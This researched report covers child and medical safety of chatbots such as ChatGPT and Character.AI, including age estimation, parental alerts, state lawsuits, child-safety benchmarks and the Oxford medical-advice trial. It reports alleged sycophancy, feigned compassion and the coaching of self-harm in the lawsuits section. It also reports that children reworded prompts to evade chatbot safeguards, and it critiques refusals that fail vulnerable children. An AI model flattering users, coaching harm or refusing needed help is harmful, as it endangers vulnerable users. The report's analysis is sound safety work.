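The automated test measures how well replies follow OpenAI's own guides to ideal behaviour, which OpenAI also used to train the model. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

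### Experiments on loneliness

Some controlled studies find that companion chatbots help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, the chatbot repeatedly reduced loneliness, and feeling heard explained much of the effect.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a longer trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, with less encouraging results. The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Some participants typed, while others talked to a chatbot with a neutral or an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal matters. Participants who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier,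 more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

The two results are compatible. A conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for an evening, and someone who has one every evening may still see less of other people. Neither study included minors or people in acute crisis, so neither explains what happened to Setzer or Raine. The results suggest that banning chatbot companionship outright would deprive some lonely adults of something useful.

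### Estimating age from behaviour

Protections for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. OpenAI requires parental consent for users aged 13 to 17, but a child can give a false age. In January 2026 the company introduced a model that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists the signals the model uses, which include how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The model also considers conversation topics, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that appear to belong to teenagers in ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter content rules.

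The system can mistake a teenager for an adult or an adult for a teenager, and reducing one kind of error increases the other. Android Authority reports that OpenAI applies the under-18 settings when the system cannot tell whether a user is an adult. OpenAI had not published either error rate when the teen version launched, which Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media complained about in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*.

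Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system with accounts registered to adults. Over a week, testers sent 982 prompts that mentioned middle school, puberty and lifts from parents, and sometimes said that the user was 13. The Indian Express reports that ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. The test doesn't provide an error rate, because many prompts came from the same accounts, and a system that analyzes habits may need more than a week. Still, keeping a user who says she is 13 in adult mode is a poor result. OpenAI could act on such statements at once, but this would restrict some adults who were joking or asking on a child's behalf.

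Adults whom the system mistakes for minors can appeal by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, which in some cases may ask for an official ID, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*. The loss of privacy therefore falls on these adults, and it may be considerable for someone who has discussed an illness or a marriage with ChatGPT.

### Alerts to parents and friends

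OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and switch off voice, memory and image generation, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. Parents can also receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in serious danger. Both the parent and the teenager have to agree to the link, so parents get no alerts if the teenager refuses or if they don't know the teenager uses ChatGPT.

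An OpenAI employee reviews flagged content before the company alerts a parent, and the company aims to send the alert within an hour. In the Common Sense Media test, more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alert within an hour, although testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after accounts are linked. That could explain the result for new accounts, but the institute that ran the test says it also tested accounts that had been linked for longer. *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that several weeks of broader testing produced only four alerts, some of them hours or days late. The institute receives part of its funding from the OpenAI Foundation, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, so it had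 no obvious financial reason to be harsh.

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name a friend or relative as a "trusted contact" in ChatGPT. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A trained reviewer then decides whether to send the alert, which gives the general reason but no transcript (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The feature respects adults' choices, but it cannot help people who have nobody to name, who may be the most likely to rely on a chatbot.

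### Crisis referrals and safer models

When a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is supposed to suggest professional help and give a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI also began moving sensitive conversations to models it considers safer. This can help users who are unwilling to call anyone, but only if software detects the danger.

Common Sense Media tested referrals with 390 mental-health prompts. Three child psychiatrists judged that 201 of them called for crisis resources. The share of replies to those 201 prompts that named a hotline fell from 33 per cent before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to 23 per cent afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68 to 58 per cent. The share that offered any medical resource fell only from 77 to 74 per cent, a difference of about six replies, going by Raj's figures.

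A hotline is not always the best referral. When a tester described a fluttering heartbeat and near-fainting after purging, ChatGPT advised telling her mother and seeing a paediatrician, and Common Sense Media praised the answer. The fall in hotline numbers may therefore overstate the decline, but about a quarter of the replies still offered no medical resource. The lawsuits point to the same two gaps. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) reports that Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023, told a Character.AI chatbot about her suicidal feelings 55 times and never got a referral. OpenAI says Raine got more than 100 referrals.

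Some plaintiffs want chatbots to end any conversation about self-harm and alert an emergency contact. Ending the chat would prevent a dangerous reply later in the conversation, but it could also leave a suicidal person alone when they most need help. A safer design might stop the role-play or general chat but keep offering a short, fixed set of crisis responses until a person takes over.

### Reminders, breaks and time limits

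Reminding users that they are talking to a machine is easy, but there is little reason to expect it to help much. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Setzer knew his chatbot was not a person, and that the app displayed a notice above the chats that its words were made up. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, he became attached without being deceived.

OpenAI says ChatGPT for Teens blocks romantic chats and prevents the chatbot from implying that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. In Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot*, OpenAI's head of child development said her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model. Removing such cues changes the product's design and should work better than a disclaimer. Common Sense Media found that the chatbot kept refusing explicit sexual role-play, but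 that is easier to test than whether teenagers become less attached to it.

ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, which users can ignore. Quiet hours are stronger because they block access, but they work only for linked accounts. OpenAI says that fewer than 2 per cent of teenage users spent more than three hours in a row on ChatGPT. A three-hour limit would therefore probably inconvenience few people, but the figure does not show whether it would help them. The figure also does not measure regular use in shorter sessions, such as forty minutes every night.

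### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI took the most drastic step, announcing in October 2025 that minors would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it capped their chats at two hours a day and gradually lowered the cap, which gave teenagers attached to its chatbots some time to adjust. Users under 18 could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with characters.

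For teenagers the company correctly identifies as minors, this removes the hazard and any comfort the chats gave. It makes age estimation far more important, because a 15-year-old who passes for an adult gets the full product. Some teenagers will have moved to other chatbots, possibly with weaker protections. Character.AI would need to follow the teenagers themselves, not just count the accounts it restricted, to learn whether they were better off.

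### The state lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of endangering children and deceiving parents, and seeks $10,000 per violation. According to Khaleej Times' *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'* (2026), the state claims that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check. OpenAI had introduced age estimation in January, so the claim seems to hold only if a check means verifying age rather than estimating it. The state also cites a study of teenagers who used Character.AI, another company's product, which is weak evidence about ChatGPT. OpenAI answered that its protections for minors lead the industry.

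Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate compassion to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions and coached some users to harm themselves or others. The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

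Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told reporters that no particular incident in Oregon had prompted the suit (KLCC, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). The state can sue without one because a consumer-protection claim depends largely on whether OpenAI misled the public about safety, and less on what caused any one death. The state also alleges negligence and public nuisance. OpenAI said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry "and not just one company".

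The families have the harder task of connecting particular conversations to particular deaths. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases filed by families and other users, and lawyers filed four more in the city in October. OpenAI argues in those proceedings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That distinction could decide whether product-liability law applies at all.

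## Whether child-safety tests measure what harms children

OpenAI defends ChatGPT with scores from its own tests, and outside groups publish their own. Such a score should reassure a parent only if the test covers the ways AI harms children. Three studies from October and November 2026 and interviews with social workers and therapists give reasons to doubt that these tests do.

### How a benchmark imitates a child

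A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Child-safety benchmarks rarely involve children. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) attributes this to ethical and practical obstacles. It would hardly be ethical to ask an eight-year-old to test whether a chatbot will discuss suicide with her. Researchers usually have a language model play the child instead.

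KORA, a benchmark for consumer apps, covers 26 risks, including grooming, emotional attachment and cheating at school, and two age groups, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. A language model acting as the child holds a conversation with the app through its ordinary interface, on default settings. A model acting as judge scores the conversation 0, 1 or 2. The testers run four conversations for each risk, or 104 per app. They also check 22 product features, such as the sign-up page and account settings, and combine both parts into a score out of 100 and a grade from A to E.

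KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* has the latest results, which cover 11 apps and 1,144 conversations. The judge failed 47 per cent of them. No app earned an A, one earned a B, and the lowest grade was an E. Seven of the 11 apps coached the simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Ten recorded the child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. The apps generally handled explicit subjects, such as sexual abuse and hate speech, better than manipulation or a child's growing attachment to the app.

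Four conversations are too few to rank two apps on any one risk. KORA also acknowledges that its artificial child may not talk like a real one and that short conversations miss bonds that form over weeks. Some evidence supports the concern about how the artificial child talks. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026), a review of research on children and AI, describes software that was trained to detect sexual risk using conversations in which adults posed as minors, and that did poorly on teenagers' private Instagram conversations.

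Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* warns that the AI judge may also miss the same things as the chatbot it is scoring. The organisation has people hold the conversations and review the replies, as in its toy tests. Human judges have limits too, as the disagreements among OpenAI's clinicians showed.

*We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, by Herlin, reports an earlier round of KORA that tested 32 models rather than finished apps. On average, the models failed nearly half of the scenarios. When the testers ran each model again and told it that it was talking to a child of a certain age, every model improved, by 26 points on average. The exact size of the gain is doubtful, because the gains that Herlin lists by subject range from 8 to 27 points, which makes an average of 26 unlikely. But if the direction is right, many models can already adjust to a child but don't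 because nobody has told them the user's age. That makes the errors in ChatGPT's age estimation more serious.

Herlin also reports that the models that most often suggested talking to a parent, teacher or other trusted adult had the best overall scores. How often models suggested this accounted statistically for 77 per cent of the variation in scores between them. If the judge gives points for mentioning an adult, some of that relationship comes from the scoring rather than from any benefit to a child.

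Some companies use the benchmark to improve their products. According to KORA, one of them, Pebble, changed its model supplier after seeing its results, then revised its instructions to the model and ran the benchmark again. This is sensible, but a company that keeps adjusting its product until the score rises may be fitting it to how the judge scores rather than making it safer for children. To find out, it would need to test the product on new scenarios written by someone else.

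Other benchmarks measure different things. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tests replies to children aged 7 to 11 with a scoring guide based on developmental psychology. *SproutBench* (2025) covers whether a model supports healthy emotional and social development. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes adults who seek a model's help in targeting minors, a danger that a test with only simulated children would miss.

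### What went wrong in 1,331 reported incidents

Another approach is to start from harm that people have reported. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, collected 1,331 incidents, most of them from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Each incident had to materially involve AI and affect at least one person under 18. The collection extends well beyond chatbots and includes a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus.

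The researchers gave each incident one code for the harm to the child, one for any wider harm to society and one for the main failure, which they defined as the failure closest to the harm.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share | Largest type within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design and governance | 779 | 59% | Use that broke the norms of its setting (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
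| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | General unreliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

By this count, the model's behaviour was the main failure in only about one incident in seven. Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models alone cannot anticipate the harms people most often report. That is probably right, but the count overstates how much such tests would miss. When Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, the researchers coded the incident as a breach of norms, not a model failure. A test that sent the same questions from a simulated 13-year-old would very likely have caught it.

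The coding can also err in the other direction. A weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as unreliability. But every detector raises some false alarms. The worse failure was that nobody had to confirm the alarm before armed police responded.

Two researchers coded the incidents independently and then resolved their disagreements. For a random sample of 150 incidents, the team measured the researchers' initial agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, firm conclusions need a value above 0.80, and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings about failures provisional.

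The four totals may be more reliable than an alpha of 0.67 suggests. The coders had most trouble separating a breach of norms from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one row of the table, so confusing the two would not change that row's total. However, the researchers did not measure agreement on the four totals.

A larger problem is that such a collection includes only incidents that someone reports. Journalists write about a handcuffed student, but rarely about a girl who gradually stops seeing her friends because she prefers a chatbot. The databases also rely mainly on English-language reports, and one product can account for many entries. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate a child's risk of harm. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect emotional dependence to be more common than their counts suggest.

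### Children who never used the product

Sexualised depiction, meaning sexual images of minors made or altered with AI, was the most common type of harm, with 316 incidents. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a "nudification" app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images, which they shared in messaging groups.

The girls had never used the app, so age checks and parental controls on their own accounts could not have protected them. A benchmark in which a simulated child talks to a chatbot cannot reveal this harm, because it only covers danger to children who are users. In a useful test, testers would try to make an image generator undress a real person, and the product would fail if they succeeded even once.

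Jiao and colleagues did not record whether the harmed child had used the system, so their data can't show how often children are harmed by systems they did not use. A third of the incidents they collected, 447, involved sexualised depiction or sexual exploitation, and they coded malicious use as the main failure in 100 of these. By that count, measures aimed only at deliberate abusers would miss most of these incidents, although some of the others probably involved malice too, since each incident received a single code.

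### When a refusal passes the test

Many benchmarks treat a refusal as the safe answer. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) objects to this, using the example of a question in MinorBench, the Singapore test set, about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. A teacher might not want a classroom chatbot to discuss it, but a 15-year-old whose friend has just passed out needs an answer at once.

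The researchers interviewed 19 people who work with vulnerable young people, many of them social workers, therapists, counsellors or psychologists. Each interviewee read two or three messages from an invented child, drawn from a set of 12 based on documented harm, along with two real chatbot replies to each message. The interviewees explained how they would have responded and whether they thought each reply would leave the child better or worse off.

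In one message, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot suggested some. The reply contained nothing that a filter would block, but it treated the relationship as normal. The interviewees preferred a reply that raised the age difference as a concern.

They also thought refusals could do harm. One interviewee described children who have heard all their lives that they have nobody to lean on. If such a child finally asks for support and the chatbot refuses, this confirms what the child already believed.

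Even accurate advice can deter a child from seeking help. One interviewee thought that a girl who did not see her relationship as abusive would never call a number labelled as a sexual assault hotline. The same interviewee objected to a reply that mentioned that American school staff must report suspected abuse. The statement is true but would probably frighten many children into silence. However, a child who confides in a teacher without knowing this may feel betrayed when social workers arrive. The interviewees did not agree on whether a chatbot should withhold such information or word it more gently.

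Cha and colleagues' interviews collected opinions about single replies from mid-2025 models, and the researchers chose pairs of replies that differed noticeably. They did not follow any children afterward. The interviews can still show what a scoring guide leaves out, because a judge that checks only for forbidden content would pass both the gift ideas and the refusal.

### A child who mentions abuse in passing

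*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) reports a more specific omission, using the example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Research on child protection has long found that children often disclose abuse indirectly, while talking about something else.

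The two researchers examined 17 safety taxonomies, which are lists of the categories that filters, benchmarks and company policies use to define harm. The lists held 174 categories, but 30 were defined too vaguely to classify. Of the remaining 144, 104 describe the model's output, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 describe the user's condition or the effect on the user. In 10 of those 15, the AI system is the source of the harm, as when a child becomes dependent on it.

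None of the 144 covers a child who reports that another person is hurting them. Several lists mention child abuse, but only as something the model must not encourage or depict. KORA has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition also concerns what the model must not say.

The omission matters more for benchmarks than for filters. A benchmark could easily include the conversation about the sore arm and score the reply. A filter may be the wrong place for such a category, because blocking the message would be the worst possible response. The audit covered only published definitions, and companies may have internal rules for these cases.

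Egal and Taskin tested what chatbots do without such a category. In August 2026, they gave five short conversations they had written to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. In one, a child hinted at distress, and in another, a child mentioned violence at home while doing homework. In the third, a child described violence and then took it back. In the fourth, a child turned to the chatbot for company after trouble at home. In the last, a child reported that a friend was being abused and asked how to keep it secret. The researchers scored the 30 replies from 0, for no acknowledgement, to 3, for the kind of open question a trained interviewer would ask, which does not suggest an answer.

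No reply scored 3. All six chatbots recognised the abuse of the friend and refused to help conceal it. All six scored below 2 when the child hinted at distress or mentioned the violence during homework. When the child took her statement back, three chatbots still treated it as important and three accepted the retraction.

Thirty replies, one per chatbot for each conversation, is a very small sample. The two researchers wrote the conversations and scored the replies themselves. They agreed on 24 of the 30 scores, but all six disagreements concerned the conversation about the friend, so the contrast between that conversation and the others depends partly on scores they had to negotiate. The finding that no reply earned a 3 is harder to dismiss. However, a chatbot that skipped the question and sent the child straight to a school counsellor would apparently not have earned a 3, and some social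 workers might prefer that reply.

### Safeguards that few people have tested

Finding a risk is of little use without a safeguard that works. Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies from 2019 to 2026, mostly in human-computer interaction, and listed 52 measures meant to protect young people from AI. Researchers had evaluated only 13, or a quarter, of these. Of the rest, 14 had been built, one had been designed and 24 had only been proposed. Five of the 36 risks in the review had no measure, even a proposed one.

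Even safeguards that have been evaluated may not protect children, because many of the evaluations measured technical performance, such as how accurately a classifier sorted messages, and did not establish whether fewer children came to harm. No study tested a safeguard after users had time to adapt to it. Children in the reviewed studies reworded their questions to get past a chatbot's protections and found ways around automated moderators, so a filter that works at first may not keep working.

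The review covers academic work in English and leaves out most clinical research and companies' internal testing, so OpenAI or Character.AI may well have tested more than it shows. But parents and regulators cannot check tests that a company keeps private. A better trial would give a safeguard to several schools, run it for a term, and then measure how many pupils got round it and how many needed help and received it.

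### Why most alarms would be false

If chatbots miss disclosures of abuse, software could look for them and report them automatically. This is difficult because disclosures, like signs of psychosis among ChatGPT's users, are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one message in 1,000 discloses abuse, and that the software detects 95 per cent of disclosures and wrongly flags 2 per cent of all other messages.

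Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are disclosures, and the software catches 95 of them. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary messages. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms are correct:

95 ÷ (95 + 1,998) ≈ 0.045, or about 4.5 per cent.

Better detection would barely help, because even if the software caught all 100 disclosures, the share of correct alarms would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half of the alarms to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 1,050 ordinary messages. The assumed detection rate is also generous, since Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky conversations between young people and AI.

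Waiting for a second sign may help less than it seems to. Suppose that the same rates apply to children instead of messages, that every abused child gives two hints, and that the software's errors are independent. Then about 69 per cent of the children it flags twice would have disclosed abuse. In practice the errors would not be independent, because a boy who sets off a false alarm by complaining about his strict father on Monday will probably set off the same one on Tuesday. An abused child may also take back the first hint and never give another.

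If only 4.5 per cent of alarms are correct, software that reported every alarm to the authorities would send them about 21 false reports for each correct one. Egal and Taskin warn that these reports would go to child-protection systems that already receive too many referrals, and that the burden would fall hardest on the families those systems serve worst. Alerting parents instead, as OpenAI does when a teenager seems to be in danger, would not solve the problem because a parent may be the abuser.

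An alarm can still be useful if the response does little harm when the alarm is wrong. The chatbot could ask an open question, or suggest talking to an adult at school or a children's helpline. This would do almost no harm to a child who was only annoyed about bedtime. A report to anyone outside the conversation needs much stronger evidence, so a trained person should read the conversation first. At five minutes each, the 2,093 alarms would take about 174 hours to review. In one study reviewed by Saha and colleagues, social-service staff warned that detecting more problems creates duties that underfunded services cannot meet.

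Reviewers would also have to read private conversations, and children who learn of this may stop confiding in the chatbot and not turn to anyone else. One way to limit the damage is to ask the child before passing anything on, except when a reviewer sees immediate danger. Some children seem to accept that exception. In research that Saha and colleagues cite, children said a chatbot should not be the only one to know when someone is in immediate danger.

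## Lay people asking for medical advice: the Oxford trial

Adults with a worrying symptom and no doctor at hand often ask a chatbot. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. These users are not attacking the product, and the models do well in medical exams. Researchers at the University of Oxford tested whether that medical knowledge helps the people who ask. They studied real people, whereas most child-safety benchmarks use simulated children. Their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, February 2026), found that people with a chatbot made no better decisions than people without one.

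### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student has a severe headache, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed where the right course of action fell on a five-point scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate, and the researchers pooled their lists.

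Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

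Participants chose one of the five actions and named all the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers counted the second answer as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and searched the participants' conversations for relevant conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
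| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right action about as often but named a relevant condition more often, in more than 40 per cent of cases according to Science News. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was.

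The choice of action matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, because someone who calls an ambulance in time does not need to know the name. The gap in choosing an action is much smaller than the fall from 94.9 to under 34.5 per cent in naming the condition, partly because the models alone chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten. Better communication would not have fixed those errors. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests a reason for them in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. She says models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, and much less from the kind of open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

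### How one headache got two answers

In the headache scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old who suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a stroke caused by bleeding into the space around the brain. The sheet also covers his engineering degree and medical history, so the participant has to decide what to tell the chatbot, and information can go missing at this step.

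One participant told GPT-4o about a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised painkillers and rest in a dark room. Another participant reported the same symptoms, but said the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to an emergency room because the cause might be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

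Bean and colleagues present this pair as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages. That is only partly fair, because the first participant didn't mention that the severe headache had started suddenly, as the second did, and this is one of the first things a doctor would want to know. But even without that detail, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs, so GPT-4o had good reason not to recommend rest. It could also have asked how quickly the headache began, and the first participant could have answered from the sheet.

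Users can receive a correct suggestion and still choose the wrong care. In the paper's illustration of the study, a participant with a headache hears that it might be meningitis and decides on urgent primary care. Meningitis is on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the condition would count as correct, but the patient needs emergency care. The list also includes cluster headache, which is painful but not an emergency, so a participant could get credit for naming it without recognizing the danger.

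Across the scenarios, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants named one in only about a third of their answers. So participants left out a relevant condition the chatbot had mentioned at least as often as the chatbot failed to mention one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions participants named in their answers, 38.7 per cent were on the lists. So participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

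This differs from simple overreliance, such as lawyers citing court cases that a chatbot had invented. The participant who accepted the advice to rest would have relied on GPT-4o too much, but many others received a correct suggestion and did not use it. A warning to trust chatbots less might help the first person but make things worse for the others.

### What the transcripts show

Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One user with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

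The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, the chatbot first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a minor term, such as "Saudi Arabia", and expanded on that. One chatbot gave part of an American phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number, although the participants were in Britain.

Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to say. Two users seemed to judge the advice as they would judge a person's, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In a kidney-stone scenario, however, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first and the user guided it to the right answer.

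Thirty transcripts are too few to estimate how common each problem is. The Star attributes about half the mistakes to "user error", which seems the wrong label for a patient who leaves out a symptom without knowing it matters. Andrew Bean, the lead author, says in the same article that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

### Why the usual tests did not predict this

Companies commonly test models' medical knowledge with licensing exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and put them to the three models. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it scored below 20 per cent. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in precise language, whereas the headache patient had to work out alone which facts to mention and how to describe them.

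The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients. They gave GPT-4o a scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. They ran each combination of scenario and model ten times, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, considerably better than the human participants.

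The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right action or none did. Real people given the same scenario and model described their symptoms differently and got different advice. GPT-4o was also trained on a great deal of medical text, and telling it to act as if it wasn't probably does little to stop it from mentioning the symptom that matters.

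The simulations also did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. If they had predicted the results perfectly, people would have scored ten points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored ten points higher. Instead, people scored only two to three points higher on choosing an action and about the same on naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, and a moderate relationship is still possible for the choice of action. A company could reasonably use simulated patients to find obvious faults, but not to estimate how well its customers will do.

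The table gives another reason to test with people. Command R+ did worst of the three at naming conditions on its own but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences in conversation are within the margin of error, so they don't prove that Command R+ communicates better. But a company that chose its model by the first row alone would have picked Llama 3 and probably gained nothing for its users.

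The same applies to products outside medicine. A test of a chatbot that advises on welfare benefits, for example, should look at which form the claimant sends in, not only at the chatbot's reply.

### Old models and healthy volunteers

The strongest reason to doubt that the result still holds is that the models are old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the tested model and that its current models are far better at health questions. According to the company's data, the current models are also about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That would address one of the main faults in the transcripts, though if GPT-4o rarely asked, they may still not ask often.

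The participants were also healthy people reading from a sheet. A volunteer paid £2.25 has less reason to read a long reply carefully than someone in pain. A real patient could also answer questions that the sheet did not cover. But the sheet mentioned the sudden onset, which a frightened patient might not think of. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

More recent studies each address part of the problem, but none discussed here repeats the whole experiment. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined how newer models respond to a vague first message. They wrote four cases that seem harmless at first and then become alarming, such as a sore leg that turns out to be swollen on one side after a long journey, which may mean a blood clot. They tried each case once on three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026.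 In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. For the sore leg, all three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain.

The models did better when the first message sounded serious. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions. So the fault still existed in mid-2026, but it seems to occur mainly when complaints sound minor. The study used four invented cases and no patients, so it can't show how often this happens or whether anyone would come to harm.

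Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to five versions of a chatbot. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis and were about 28 per cent more accurate on average. A chatbot that worked through doctors' standard questions did about as well as one that chose its own questions.

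Google's researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if it was among the chatbot's five best guesses. They could check this only for the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis. The results strongly support asking questions first but do not show what users did with the answer. Five diagnoses are also more than twice as many as the Oxford participants had to choose from.

### Trials with better results

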